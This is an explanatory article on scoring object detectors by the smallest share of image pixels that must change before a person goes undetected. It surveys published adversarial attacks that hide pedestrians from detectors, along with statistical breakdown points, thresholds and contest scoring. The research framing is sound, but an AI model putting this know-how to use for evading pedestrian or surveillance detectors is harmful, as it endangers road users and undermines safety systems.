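# Measuring a vision model's robustness by the smallest part of an image that must change before it misses a person

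## How a detector finds a person and what it means to alter an image

An object detector is a computer vision model that takes an image and outputs a box around each object it finds, with a class label ("person", "bus") and a confidence score. Driver-assistance systems, roadside cameras and video surveillance use detectors to find people.

A detector that reliably finds people in ordinary photographs can miss a person after a small part of the image changes. In *To Make Yourself Invisible with Adversarial Semantic Contours*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) started with a photograph in which a detector called DETR put a box around a woman. They changed 2% of the pixels in the area she occupied, choosing pixels around the outline of her body, and the box disappeared. DETR still found the other objects near her. The same method made a detector miss a pedestrian in a street scene taken from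 a dataset for self-driving cars.

The case suggests scoring a model by the smallest part of the image that must change before it misses the person, measured as a share of the pixels. The larger that share, the more robust the model is on that image. Matheson (2019), in *How to tell whether machine-learning systems are robust enough*, describes a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that applies the same idea to simpler models. It searches for the smallest change that causes an error and treats a larger minimum as a sign of a more resistant network. The MIT group measured how much pixels had to brighten or darken, whereas the score here measures how many pixels must change.

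The score measures robustness only if the person stays visible in the altered image. *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems* (Hasan, Salek and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that pasted background from earlier frames over the pedestrians and vehicles in video of a road intersection in South Carolina. Detections fell by up to 97.59%. This is a security problem, but it isn't evidence that the detector is brittle, because the objects it missed were no longer in the altered frames.

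### From pixels to boxes

A digital image is a grid of pixels. In a colour image, each pixel holds three numbers, for red, green and blue, usually whole numbers from 0 to 255 (many papers rescale them to between 0 and 1). A photograph 640 pixels wide and 480 high has 307,200 pixels, so a model's only input is 921,600 numbers. If the woman in the example filled 10,000 pixels of such a photograph, altering 2% of her area would change 200 pixels, or about 0.07% of the whole image. Since the same alteration can be reported as either percentage, a reader needs to know which area the percentage refers to.

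To alter an image is to replace some of these numbers with others in the permitted range. Enforcing that range can decide the result. In *SparseFool*, Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018) tried a method that let values fall outside it, and the method fooled an image-recognition network almost every time by changing 0.037% of the pixels on average. When they forced the values back between 0 and 255, as ordinary image files require, the success rate dropped to 13%.

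How the numbers become boxes depends on the detector's design. *We Can Always Catch You* (2021) describes the steps for YOLO ("you only look once"), a family of fast detectors whose method is easy to follow. The model divides the image into a square grid. Each cell produces a fixed number of candidate boxes, and each box comes with five numbers: two for its position, two for its size, and an object confidence, which estimates the probability that the box contains anything. The cell also gives a probability for each class, assuming an object is present. A box's score is its object confidence multiplied by the class probability. With a grid of 7 by 7 cells and two boxes per cell, one image yields 98 candidates, most of which contain nothing of interest.

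The detector then discards most of the candidates. It removes every box whose score is below a fixed number, the confidence threshold, and where several of the remaining boxes cover the same object, it keeps only the best one. The predictions that remain are the output, as *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (2020) explains for YOLO.

A modest change in a detector's outputs can remove a detection entirely, as an invented example shows. Suppose the best box on a pedestrian has an object confidence of 0.9 and a "person" probability of 0.8. Its score is the product of the two, 0.72, which passes a threshold of 0.5. If an alteration lowers only the object confidence, to 0.6, the score falls to 0.48 and the box is discarded, even though the "person" probability is still 0.8. With a threshold of 0.3, the box would have survived the same alteration. The number of pixels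 that must change to hide someone therefore depends on both the model and its threshold.

*A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) classifies detectors by how they produce boxes. YOLO is a one-stage detector. A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain an object, then refines and classifies them. DETR, which uses the transformer architecture, predicts its boxes directly and needs no separate step to remove duplicates. All of these designs output boxes with labels and scores, to which a threshold can be applied, and this shared output matters more for scoring than the differences between them.

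The usual measure of how well a predicted box matches the true box around a person is IoU (intersection over union), the area that the two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. If the true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and a predicted box of the same size is shifted 10 pixels to the right, they share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. With a shift of 20 pixels, the IoU is 2,000 / 6,000, or about 0.33. Zhang and colleagues counted an object as detected if some box had an IoU above 0.5 with it and a score above the threshold, which they set at 0.5 for seven of their nine detectors and at 0.3 for the other two. The box shifted by 20 pixels would therefore be a miss, even though it covers half of the true box.

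The pixels that produce a detection often include some outside its box. Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Out-of-the-box*, looked for minimal sets of pixels that still give the same detection when the rest of the image is masked. In 62.45% of cases, the set extended beyond the box. They then blurred, shifted or otherwise disturbed these pixels in a single step. With a YOLO model, disturbing the part inside the box removed the detection in 7.8% of attempts, against 3.3% for the part outside. But the successful changes outside were smaller, averaging about 948 pixels against 3,001 inside. These results cover objects of all kinds, not people in particular, but they suggest that a search confined to the person's own pixels may overlook the smallest alteration that works.

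Most such measurements come from classifiers, which are simpler than detectors. A classifier takes a whole image and returns the label with the highest output value. It draws no boxes and usually has no threshold, and a change to the image only has to make a wrong label's value exceed the right one's for it to fail. To hide a person from a detector, the change must make every candidate box that would count as a match fall below the threshold, change its label or move off the person. It would therefore be a mistake to treat a pixel count from a classifier as an estimate for a detector. Nguyen and colleagues note that research on attacks against detectors remains limited compared with the extensive literature on classifiers.

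### Three ways to size an alteration

Researchers measure the difference between an original image and an altered one in several ways, and the choice affects which alterations count as small. The L0 distance is the number of pixels that differ, however large each difference is. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single value. The L2 distance is the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

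Consider a grey image of four pixels, with one number each: 50, 120, 200 and 90.

| Alteration | New values | L0 | L-infinity | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel, large change | 50, 200, 200, 90 | 1 | 80 | 80 |
| All pixels, medium change | 90, 160, 240, 130 | 4 | 40 | 80 |
| One pixel, tiny change | 51, 120, 200, 90 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The L2 distance in the second row is the square root of 4 × 40², which is 80, the same as in the first row. The first alteration is a quarter the size of the second by L0, and twice the size by L-infinity. As the third row shows, a drawback of counting pixels is that a change of 1, which nobody could see, counts as much as a change of 80. In a colour image, a pixel counts once towards L0 if any of its three numbers has changed.

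The distances also produce different-looking images. An L-infinity limit, like the one *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios* (2022) uses, lets every pixel change slightly, which adds faint noise across the image. An L0 limit leaves most of the image untouched but lets the remaining pixels change by any amount. Modas and colleagues observe that these changes are usually strong and quite visible. A score based on how much of the image must change is an L0 score, so a model can do well on it and still fail when every pixel changes slightly.

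A worst-case alteration is found by searching for a change that makes the model fail, while a random alteration sets randomly chosen pixels to random values.

### The first few-pixel failures

The work that started the field already showed the gap between the two. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the change with the smallest L2 distance that would give an image a chosen wrong label, while keeping the pixel values in range. They found such changes for every network they studied, often too faint to see, and called the resulting images "adversarial examples". On handwritten digits, changes found by searching, with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise about sixteen times as strong made the digits hardly readable but left accuracy at 51%. These results don't show how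 few pixels need to change, because minimising L2 tends to spread a change thinly over much of the image.

Two years later, *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) reported the share of pixels changed, which makes it a direct precursor of the score. It also used handwritten digits, in images of 28 by 28 pixels. Its algorithm computes how each output of the network responds to each pixel and records the results in an "adversarial saliency map". It then picks the two pixels that together do most to raise the output for a chosen wrong digit and lower the outputs for the others, sets both pixels to full intensity, and repeats until the label changes or 14.5% of the pixels have been changed. Across 270,000 attempts, it succeeded 97.10% of the time and changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, about 32 out of 784.

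That average covers only the successes, and including the failures raises it to 4.44%. The average probably still overstates how much had to change. The algorithm never restores a pixel it has altered, so it may have missed a smaller set that would have worked. It also had to produce a particular wrong digit, when any wrong digit would have been an error. Papernot and colleagues also tested whether people could still recognize the altered digits. Volunteers correctly identified 95.3% of the unaltered images and about 90% of those with up to 14.29% of the pixels changed.

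*One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) allows a change of any strength to only one pixel. It searches for the change with differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidates (here 400), combines them into new ones and retains whichever do better. The search needs only the classifier's output probabilities. The attack succeeded on 68.36% of small pictures of animals and vehicles, which measured 32 by 32 pixels, so one pixel was 0.098% of the image. It succeeded on 16.04% of larger photographs, in a test of 150 images and a single network. Those photographs measured 227 by 227 pixels, so one pixel was about 0.002% of the image, roughly a fiftieth of its share in the small pictures.

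The best-known figure, 68.36%, is too high for the present purpose because it comes from a version of the dataset whose images already contained blur, stray pixels and other damage, and because the test included images that the networks had already misclassified. When Su and colleagues used the original dataset, CIFAR-10, and only images that the networks classified correctly, changing one pixel caused a misclassification in 22.60%, 35.20% and 31.40% of images on three networks. On the damaged images, they also tried a hundred random one-pixel changes per image instead of a search. This worked for 49.70% of images on one network, compared with 68.71% for the search, and for 15.57% on another, compared with 63.53%. The benefit of searching seems to vary a good deal between networks.

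These three early studies all concern classifiers, and none tested for people. Later work found that detectors fail in a similar way. *RPATTACK* (2021) hid every object in a standard test set from YOLO v4 and Faster R-CNN by changing 0.45% of the pixels on average. Navaratnarajah and colleagues tested an existing search method on images with one detected object each, altering at most 0.5% of the image. They report that it removed the detection in 76.9% of cases with a newer YOLO model, and that RT-DETR, a transformer-based detector, was more robust. Both results are for objects in general. Zhang and colleagues tested detection of 1,000 people from a collection of everyday photographs. DETR found 99.6% of them in the original images, and 5.2% after changes to no more than 5% of each person's area.

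## The smallest altered fraction as a measure

The percentages in these studies are the share of pixels that particular attacks changed, and a better search might have found an attack that changed fewer. A model's robustness score has to be based on the smallest change that works, whether or not anyone has found it.

Take an image x in which a model detects a person. Let x′ be any altered version whose values stay in the permitted range, d(x, x′) the number of pixels in which the two images differ (the L0 distance), and N the number of pixels in the image. The smallest altered fraction for that image is

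s(x) = min d(x, x′) / N, over all x′ on which the model fails.

A detector fails, roughly, when no box matching the person scores above the confidence threshold. Suppose that changing 200 pixels in a 640 by 480 photograph can make the detector miss the person, but changing 199 never does. The smallest altered fraction, s(x), is then 200 / 307,200, or about 0.065%. A successful attack with 200 pixels shows only that s(x) is no higher than this. The model's overall score is the average or median of s(x) over a set of test images.

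If the detector misses the person in the original image, no change is needed, so s(x) is 0. It makes sense to leave such images out when judging an attack, as Su and colleagues did in their stricter test. But leaving them out can make a model look better than it is. A detector that finds only large, well-lit pedestrians would be scored on those alone, and might score higher than one that also finds distant pedestrians.

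McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, count the average size of the smallest alteration that changes a model's output among the original definitions of robustness, though their own experiments use the L2 distance. They criticise this definition because it can't distinguish a system that stays mostly accurate beyond that size from one whose accuracy collapses. For example, two detectors could each miss a pedestrian after 200 well-chosen pixel changes, but only a handful of sets of 200 pixels might work on the first, while almost any 200 would work on the second. Both get the same s(x), although random specks on the lens would make the second miss the pedestrian far more often. McCoppin and colleagues therefore think the definition suits deliberate attacks better than natural disturbances.

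### What counts as a change

The definition above counts pixels, but a researcher can instead count channel values, the three numbers that make up each pixel of a colour image. In an image of N pixels, an alteration that replaces all three values in 100 pixels changes 100 of N pixels and 300 of 3N channel values, which is the same fraction. If it replaces only the red value in each of those pixels, it still changes 100 pixels but only 100 of the 3N channel values. The fraction of channel values changed is therefore at least a third of the fraction of pixels changed, and at most equal to it.

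Researchers also have to decide how far a changed pixel may move from its original value. A pixel on a dark coat might be allowed to turn bright green, or only to become somewhat lighter or darker. A limit rules out some alterations and adds none, so it can raise s(x) but never lower it. McIntyre-Garcia, Heymans and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Minimalist Adversarial Perturbations to Test Object-Detection Models*, drew their changes from a limited range around the original values, so their pixel counts are not comparable with those from a test that lets pixels take any value. Allowing any value makes the test harder for the model and the score simpler, since a score obtained under a limit can't be interpreted without knowing the limit.

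The tester must also choose which copy of the image to alter, because many detectors shrink a large frame before processing it. If the frame shrinks to a third of its width and height, one pixel in the smaller copy corresponds to nine in the original.

### What to divide by

The denominator affects the score at least as much as these choices do. Suppose a person appears 40 pixels wide and 100 high in a video frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels. At half the distance, the same person would appear twice as wide and twice as high. In this simplified example, the person fills the whole bounding box.

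| | Distant person | Same person at half the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Size in pixels | 40 × 100 | 80 × 200 |
| Pixels in the person's box | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Box as a share of the frame | 0.19% | 0.77% |
| A tenth of the box, in pixels | 400 | 1,600 |
| A tenth of the box, as a share of the frame | 0.019% | 0.077% |
| 0.1% of the frame, in pixels | 2,074 | 2,074 |
| 0.1% of the frame, as a share of the box | 52% | 13% |

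Suppose a detector loses the person in both frames once a tenth of the body changes. If the score is the changed area divided by the whole image, it is four times as high for the nearer person, though the same proportion of the body has changed. If the changed area is divided by the box instead, the score is 10% in both frames. A fixed share of the frame is just as uneven, since 0.1% of it equals about half of the distant person's area but only about an eighth of the nearer person's.

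A whole-image score depends heavily on how large the people in the test images are. If one detector scores 0.02% on roadside video and another scores 0.08% on holiday photographs, the difference may come entirely from how large the people appear. Testing both detectors on the same images avoids this problem, but an average over those images still gives most weight to the people nearest the camera, because their fractions are the largest.

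McIntyre-Garcia and colleagues searched for small alterations that affect the detection of objects in general, not only people. They tried to minimize the number of changed pixels as a fraction of the pixels inside the objects' boxes. They took these boxes from the detector under test, which is convenient for a search but makes detectors harder to compare. If one detector draws a box of 4,000 pixels around a pedestrian and another draws one of 5,000, the same 400 changed pixels count as 10% for the first and 8% for the second. Using boxes drawn by human annotators avoids this problem.

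Dividing by the box has other drawbacks. A body rarely fills its box, and if it fills half, changing a tenth of the box can mean changing a fifth of the body. Navaratnarajah and colleagues found that changes outside the box can also remove a detection. If those changes are counted, the result is no longer a share of the box and can in principle exceed 100%. The score may also vary with distance, since a detector may need a larger part of a small, blurred figure than of a large, sharp one. The box is still a better denominator than the frame for people at varying distances. Readers can work out either fraction if a study gives the number of changed pixels and the sizes of the box and frame.

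### The breakdown point in statistics

Statisticians had already studied a similar problem, with bad data in place of altered pixels. Hampel (1971), in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness*, defined the "breakdown point" of an estimator, which is roughly the smallest share of bad data that can ruin an estimate. Donoho and Huber gave the version closest to the pixel score in 1983, for finite samples. As Davies and Gather (2005) explain in *Breakdown and Groups*, the breakdown point for a sample of n values is k / n, where k is the smallest number of values that, if replaced with any numbers at all, can move the estimate arbitrarily far from its original value.

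The five measurements 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 have a mean and median of 4. Replacing the 6 with a million moves the mean to about 200,000, and a larger replacement could move it arbitrarily far. Because one bad value is enough to do this, the mean's breakdown point is 1/5, or 1/n for n measurements. The median is still 4 after that change, and it stays there if the 5 becomes a million too. It takes three bad values to move the median arbitrarily far. *The Breakdown Point* (Davies and Gather, 2007) gives the general formula for the median's breakdown point: (n + 1) / 2, rounded down, divided by n. For large samples, this is about half.

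The breakdown point is defined almost the same way as s(x), with data values in place of pixels. Both measures count the items changed, ignore how far each one moves, and divide by the total. Both assume the most damaging choice of items and values. Both can also vary from case to case. The 2007 paper gives an example with the median absolute deviation, which measures spread as the median distance of the values from their median. In a sample of 11 values, five of which are 1.3, changing one more value to 1.3 makes more than half the sample identical. The measured spread drops to zero, which statisticians also count as breakdown, so the breakdown point is 1/11. In a sample of 11 without repeated values, it is 5/11. Similarly, one detector can have quite different values of s(x) on two photographs.

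The two measures differ in what they count as failure. An estimate breaks down when bad data can push it towards infinity, so nobody has to decide how large an error is too large. Davies and Gather remark that replacing infinity with some large number would destroy the definition's simplicity. A detector's output is bounded, and the detector misses a person as soon as the score falls below the confidence threshold, so s(x) depends on that threshold. Unlike the median, which is the same whatever order the data come in, a detector also depends on where each pixel is, so 200 changes along a person's outline may make it miss the person when 200 changes in the sky can't.

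The ceilings also differ. For estimators of a typical value that shift along with the data, Davies and Gather show that the breakdown point cannot exceed about one half. One of their example samples contains 1.5, 1.8 and 1.3, plus the same three numbers with a huge constant added. Nothing in the sample shows which three are genuine, so any such estimator can be badly wrong. No comparable rule sets a detector's ceiling at half the pixels. For the distant person in the table, the ceiling is at most 0.19% of the frame, because the person occupies only that much. Comparing a detector's 0.02% with the median's 50% therefore does not show that the detector is thousands of times more fragile.

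Hampel (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, treats the breakdown point as a flexible tool and says that different needs require different definitions. The same seems right for s(x), provided that people who report it say which definition they used.

### Why a higher score can be worse

Statisticians found that they couldn't simply maximise the breakdown point. An estimator that always returns 0 has a breakdown point of 1, the highest possible, because no bad data can move it. Davies and Gather give this example for a regression problem, and argue that breakdown points are worth comparing only among estimators that respond properly when the data shift. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, calls uncritical insistence on a breakdown point near 50% "just as foolish" as uncritical use of a procedure with a breakdown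 point below 5%.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, point out that a classifier that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust but useless. Similarly, a detector that reported a person in every possible box would never miss anyone, however much of the image changed. A report of s(x) should therefore also give the detector's false-alarm rate.

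An alteration can also remove the person from the image, a problem that false alarms on ordinary images don't cover. Hasan and colleagues did this by pasting background over pedestrians. A detector that then reports no person is correct, but s(x) would record a failure if it counts every alteration that makes the detection disappear.

Let e(x) be the smallest fraction of the image that must change before human viewers judge that the person is gone. For the distant pedestrian, e(x) is at most 0.19%, the share of the frame that the person fills. It may be less, since viewers may lose sight of the person before all of those pixels have changed. If s(x) is below e(x), the detector misses a person whom viewers can still see. If s(x) is above e(x), the detector still reports a person in an image where viewers no longer see one. The best value of s(x) is therefore e(x), but a detector with that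 value may still miss the person after a larger alteration that leaves the figure clearly visible, such as bright dots scattered over the whole frame.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) uses the term excessive invariance for the second kind of error, in which the content of the image changes but the model's answer does not. In one of the paper's examples with handwritten digits, changing 20 of the 784 pixels (2.6%) turns a 3 into a 5 for a human reader, but an overly robust classifier still labels it a 3.

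To alter a digit so that people would see a different one, the researchers searched the training set for the nearest image of another digit, allowing small rotations, shifts and changes of size. They kept only the pixels that differed by more than half the full brightness range, grouped them into clusters, and tried applying only some of the clusters, to drop changes that didn't affect the digit's identity. Forty people then labelled the results. For 55 of the 100 images, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit. The successful alterations changed 25.9 pixels on average, about 3.3% of the image.

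Tramèr and colleagues then compared six classifiers in two tests. In the first, an ordinary attack could change up to 25 pixels, and the correct answer was still the original digit. The second used the edited images that people now read as a different digit, so the correct answer was the new digit.

| Classifier | Correct after an attack on 25 pixels | Agreed with people on the edited digits |
|---|---|---|
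| No defence | 0% | 80% |
| Trained against small changes to every pixel (L-infinity) | 0% | 56% |
| ABS (analysis by synthesis) | 43% | 58% |
| Binary-ABS | 63% | 47% |
| Sparse Fourier defence, for few-pixel changes | 45% | 38% |
| Trained against L2 changes | 40% | 27% |

The undefended classifier does as badly as a model can when measured by a pixel budget, but it agreed with people most often. Binary-ABS resisted the attack best but agreed with people more often than two less resistant models did, so the six results don't establish a steady trade-off between resistance and agreement. A better-controlled comparison in the same work points more clearly to one. Tramèr and colleagues trained models of a single design against progressively larger alterations. As the alterations grew, accuracy under the 25-pixel attack rose from 41% to 59% and then 65%, and the models agreed less with people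 about the edited digits.

The digits also show why a better choice of budget wouldn't solve the problem. People could still read most of the digits in which Papernot and colleagues had changed up to 112 pixels, yet 20 well-placed pixels were enough to turn a 3 into a 5. A model that ignored every change of up to 112 pixels would therefore misread the new 5. A model that ignored only changes of fewer than 20 pixels might still misread a legible digit with 112 stray marks. Tramèr and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Suppose a distance measure always placed an image closer to every image with the same content than to any image with different content. A model could then classify every image correctly by storing one example of each class and giving each new image the label of the nearest example. Finding such a measure is therefore as hard as solving the recognition problem, and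 counting pixels doesn't provide one.

A classifier can be provably robust and still give wrong answers. One that Tramèr and colleagues tested was mathematically guaranteed to keep its answer on 87% of test digits when each pixel's brightness changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. On 50 digits that one of the researchers had edited by hand within that limit, it agreed with human readers 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but the limit was wide enough for one digit to be turned into another. The limit applied to brightness rather than the number of pixels changed, but a guarantee about the number of pixels can have the same problem.

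All of this evidence comes from images of digits. Tramèr and colleagues chose digits because models had not yet become robust to sizeable changes on any other images. They expect the same problem in any collection of images that contains small objects, since a small change is enough to cover one up. In an example from Jacobsen and colleagues, removing a tennis ball from a photograph produced a slightly smaller L2 distance (23.2) than adding nearly invisible noise (24.3). A distant pedestrian also takes up little of an image, so a small change could remove one.

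For the person detectors described earlier, brittleness looks like the more pressing fault. DETR missed almost everyone after changes to no more than 5% of each person's area, which is probably far too little to hide a person from a human viewer. Excessive invariance would matter more for a detector hardened against large pixel budgets. The definition of s(x) can account for this invariance by taking the minimum only over altered images in which people still see the person. The measurement then depends partly on human judgement, and viewers won't always agree on whether a half-erased figure is still a person.

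### A limit that applies to every classifier

No model design can avoid a mathematical limit on pixel-count robustness. In *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, Dai and Gifford (2021) consider all possible images of n by n pixels, where each value comes from a finite set such as the whole numbers from 0 to 255. They define a classifier as any rule that assigns one of a finite number of labels to each image. They call a class "interesting" if it contains at least one image and no more than half of all possible images. At most one class can be larger than that, and their theorem doesn't cover it.

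Their main theorem is stated in terms of channel values, and a remark in the proof gives the version for pixels. For any c > 0 and any interesting class, the share of images in the class that keep their label under every change of up to cn + 2 pixels is less than 2e^(−2c²). With c = 1.5, this bound is about 2.2%, so for more than 97% of the images in the class, some change of at most 1.5n + 2 pixels produces a different label.

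| Image size | Pixel changes that suffice for more than 97% of the class | Share of the image |
|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28 | 44 | 5.6% |
| 224 × 224 | 338 | 0.67% |
| 1,440 × 1,440 | 2,162 | 0.10% |

The last row has exactly as many pixels as a 1920 by 1080 frame, and the proof depends on the number of pixels in the frame, not its shape. The required number of changes grows with the side length of the image, while the number of pixels grows with the square of that length, so the fraction shrinks towards zero as resolution rises. The theorem also covers a detector if its output is reduced to a label, such as whether it reports a person anywhere in the frame.

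The proof treats every possible image as a point and links two points if their images differ in a single pixel. Adding every image within about n steps to any set that isn't tiny makes the set much larger. Suppose that many images in a class were robust, meaning that every image within cn + 2 steps of them had the same label. The robust images and their neighbours would then all belong to the class, but together they would form a set larger than the class. This is a contradiction, so the robust images must be few.

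Dai and Gifford also show that no general theorem could give a much stronger limit. They describe a classifier that adds up all the channel values and uses the total to label the image dark or light. For colour images of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, their formula implies that at least 60% of the dark images keep their label whichever 171 channel values change. The example proves that some classifiers reach robustness that grows in proportion to n, although classifying images by brightness has little practical use.

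The theorem implies much less about photographs of people than its title suggests. It gives equal weight to every possible grid of pixel values, and nearly all such grids look like television static. Photographs are such a tiny share of them that the theorem allows every photograph in a class to be among the 2.2% of grids that may resist such changes. So it doesn't show that changing 2,162 pixels can hide any given pedestrian in a video frame. Nor does it explain the failures that attacks have found on photographs, many of which need far fewer changes.

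The limit also holds for human vision. Dai and Gifford imagine a person who labels images on a monitor and leaves static unlabelled. The labelled images make up less than half of all possible images, so the theorem applies. If the images are n pixels wide, changing around n pixels can turn most of the labelled ones into images the person would not label. Line drawings help explain how so few pixels can matter. A line across the image takes about n pixels, and Dai and Gifford show that a thin outline of a parachute adds a parachute to a photograph or to pure noise. They conclude that a computer vision system consistent with human vision should not be robust to every small change, because some small changes alter what people see.

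## What counts as losing a person

The smallest fraction of an image that must change depends on what counts as failure. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, name three kinds of failure: an object can go undetected, get the wrong label, or get a box in the wrong place. Testers must also decide how low a box's score can fall before the person counts as lost, how many people in the image must disappear and, in video, for how long.

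### The confidence threshold

In an invented photograph of 640 by 480 pixels, a detector gives a pedestrian's box a score of 0.95. The table shows the lowest score possible after changing a given number of pixels, and whether the detector still reports the pedestrian at each of three score thresholds.

| Pixels changed | Score of the box | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
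| 0 | 0.95 | found | found | found |
| 50 | 0.88 | lost | found | found |
| 150 | 0.60 | lost | found | found |
| 300 | 0.45 | lost | lost | found |
| 500 | 0.28 | lost | lost | lost |

Altering 150 pixels makes the detector miss the person at a threshold of 0.9 but not at 0.3. If the smallest number of altered pixels that causes a miss is 50 at a threshold of 0.9, 300 at 0.5 and 500 at 0.3, then the smallest altered fractions of the image are 0.016%, 0.098% and 0.163%. The last figure is ten times the first, although the detector and the photograph are the same. One published test described below uses a threshold of 0.9, and another uses 0.3 for one of its detectors.

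In *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?*, Xu, Wang and Lu (2026) use the threshold to estimate how hard a pedestrian is to hide. The estimate uses a margin, which is the logarithm of the box's score minus the logarithm of the threshold. For a box that scores 0.72, the margin is 0.36 at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.88 at 0.3. In its simplest form, the estimate divides the margin by the rate at which it falls when the image changes in the most damaging direction. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 doesn't change that rate, so the estimated distance to failure becomes 2.4 times as long. (The full formula also allows for curvature, which is change in the rate along the way.) This is an L2 distance, so the factor of 2.4 doesn't apply to pixel counts, but a lower threshold can only raise those too.

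A tester could therefore make any detector look more robust by lowering its threshold, though the detector would then draw more false boxes. If the threshold is raised to 0.9, a pedestrian whose box scores 0.85 in the original image is already lost, and s(x) is 0. The obvious choice is the threshold that the detector uses in service. Comparing two detectors is harder because a score of 0.5 may not mean the same thing for both. One may give nearly every real pedestrian more than 0.95, while the other rarely goes above 0.7. A fairer comparison would set each threshold so that the two detectors raise the same number of false alarms on ordinary images.

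### Misplaced boxes and wrong labels

A high-scoring box counts as a detection only if its overlap (IoU) with the person's true box exceeds some limit. The shifted box in the earlier example, with an overlap of 0.33, is a miss if the limit is 0.5 and a match if the limit is 0.3. Winter and colleagues found both limits in published attacks. The right limit depends on the purpose. A box that covers half of a pedestrian may be good enough to make a car brake, but not to measure how far away the pedestrian is.

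The tester also has to check for a match in the detector's final output. Xu and colleagues point out that suppressing the best box for a person can leave an overlapping box in its place, so they count a person as hidden only if no "person" box matches after all the filtering. A search that tracked only the original box could record a success when the detector still found the person.

If the box stays in place but its label changes from "person" to "dog", the system has detected an obstacle without recognising it as a person. Whether that is a failure depends on how the rest of the system uses the label. In tests by Navaratnarajah and colleagues, a search that removed 76.9% of a YOLO model's detections changed the label in only 5.6% of cases under the same pixel limit, and added a false box in 88.2%. A single "success rate" for this detector could therefore be any of these three figures, depending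 on which outcome is counted. Counting wrong labels as losses would add at most 5.6 percentage points to the removal rate, so the rule on labels hardly matters here. These images each had one detected object of any kind, and the result could be different for a detector that has to tell pedestrians from cyclists.

### One person or everyone, one frame or many

Suppose a photograph shows three pedestrians, and hiding each one alone from the detector means changing at least 100, 250 and 600 pixels respectively. If missing any one person counts as failure, the smallest change that causes failure is 100 pixels. If only missing all three counts, the smallest change is at least 600 pixels, and perhaps as many as 950 if the three sets of changes neither help nor hinder each other.

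Adding people to an image can push these two results in opposite directions. A fourth pedestrian who doesn't affect the other three can lower the "anyone" figure but never raise it, because the search has one more chance to find an easy target. The "everyone" figure can only rise or stay the same, because there is one more person to hide. The same detector would therefore tend to look more brittle on crowded streets than on quiet ones under the "anyone" rule, and more robust under the "everyone" rule. Computing a separate s(x) for each person avoids the problem.

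The number of objects seems to matter a good deal in practice. Navaratnarajah and colleagues ran a smaller test on scenes with several detected objects, and the highest removal rate any method reached under a pixel limit was 16%.

Most tests use single images, but cameras on cars and roadsides record video. At 30 frames a second, a car travelling at 50 km/h moves about half a metre between frames, so one missed frame probably does little harm if the detector finds the pedestrian in the next. Over 30 frames, the car travels almost 14 metres. A rule that counts a person as lost only after 30 missed frames in a row makes failure harder to cause, because the alteration has to keep working while the person and the background move. The rule can also hide a poor detector, since one that found the pedestrian only in every 30th frame would never be recorded as failing. Reporting the longest gap and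 the share of frames missed would expose this.

### A contest with a limit of 5,000 pixels

In 2020 Alibaba and Tsinghua University ran a contest that came close to measuring the smallest altered fraction for detectors. *Efficient Warm Restart Adversarial Attack for Object Detection* (Liu, Zhu and Huang, 2020), by the winning team, describes the rules. Entrants received about 1,000 everyday photographs, each resized to 500 by 500 pixels, and had to make detectors report nothing in them. They could change at most 2% of each image, which is 5,000 of its 250,000 pixels, in at most ten connected regions. They could change each pixel by any amount. *Fooling Object Detectors*, by Zhang, Wang and Ruan, reports that pixels touching only at a corner counted as connected, so a thin diagonal line was a single region.

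Entrants knew two of the detectors, YOLOv4 and Faster R-CNN, and could compute how these responded to each pixel. The organisers also tested the altered images on two detectors that they had not disclosed. For each image and detector, an entry earned

points = (1 − min(B, B′) / B) × (2 − R / 5,000),

where B is the number of boxes in the original image, B′ the number in the altered image and R the number of pixels changed. The first factor is the share of boxes that disappeared. The second rewards economy, and falls from almost 2 for a tiny alteration to 1 for one that uses the whole allowance. The table works this out for an image with four boxes.

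| Boxes left out of four | Pixels changed | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 5,000 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.45 |
| 4 or more | any number | 0 |

Hiding every object by changing 5,000 pixels scores barely more than hiding half of them by changing 1,000. This scoring works well for a contest, but it is hard to convert a score back into a measure of robustness. A score of 0.9 could mean that half of the boxes vanished after 1,000 pixels changed or that nine in ten vanished after 5,000 changed.

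The formula also counts boxes regardless of what they contain. If an alteration hides a pedestrian but creates a false box on a wall, the number of boxes is unchanged and the entry scores nothing. Moving the pedestrian's box across the street or changing its label to "dog" also scores nothing. Removing a false box that the detector had drawn on the original image scores as much as removing a pedestrian's box.

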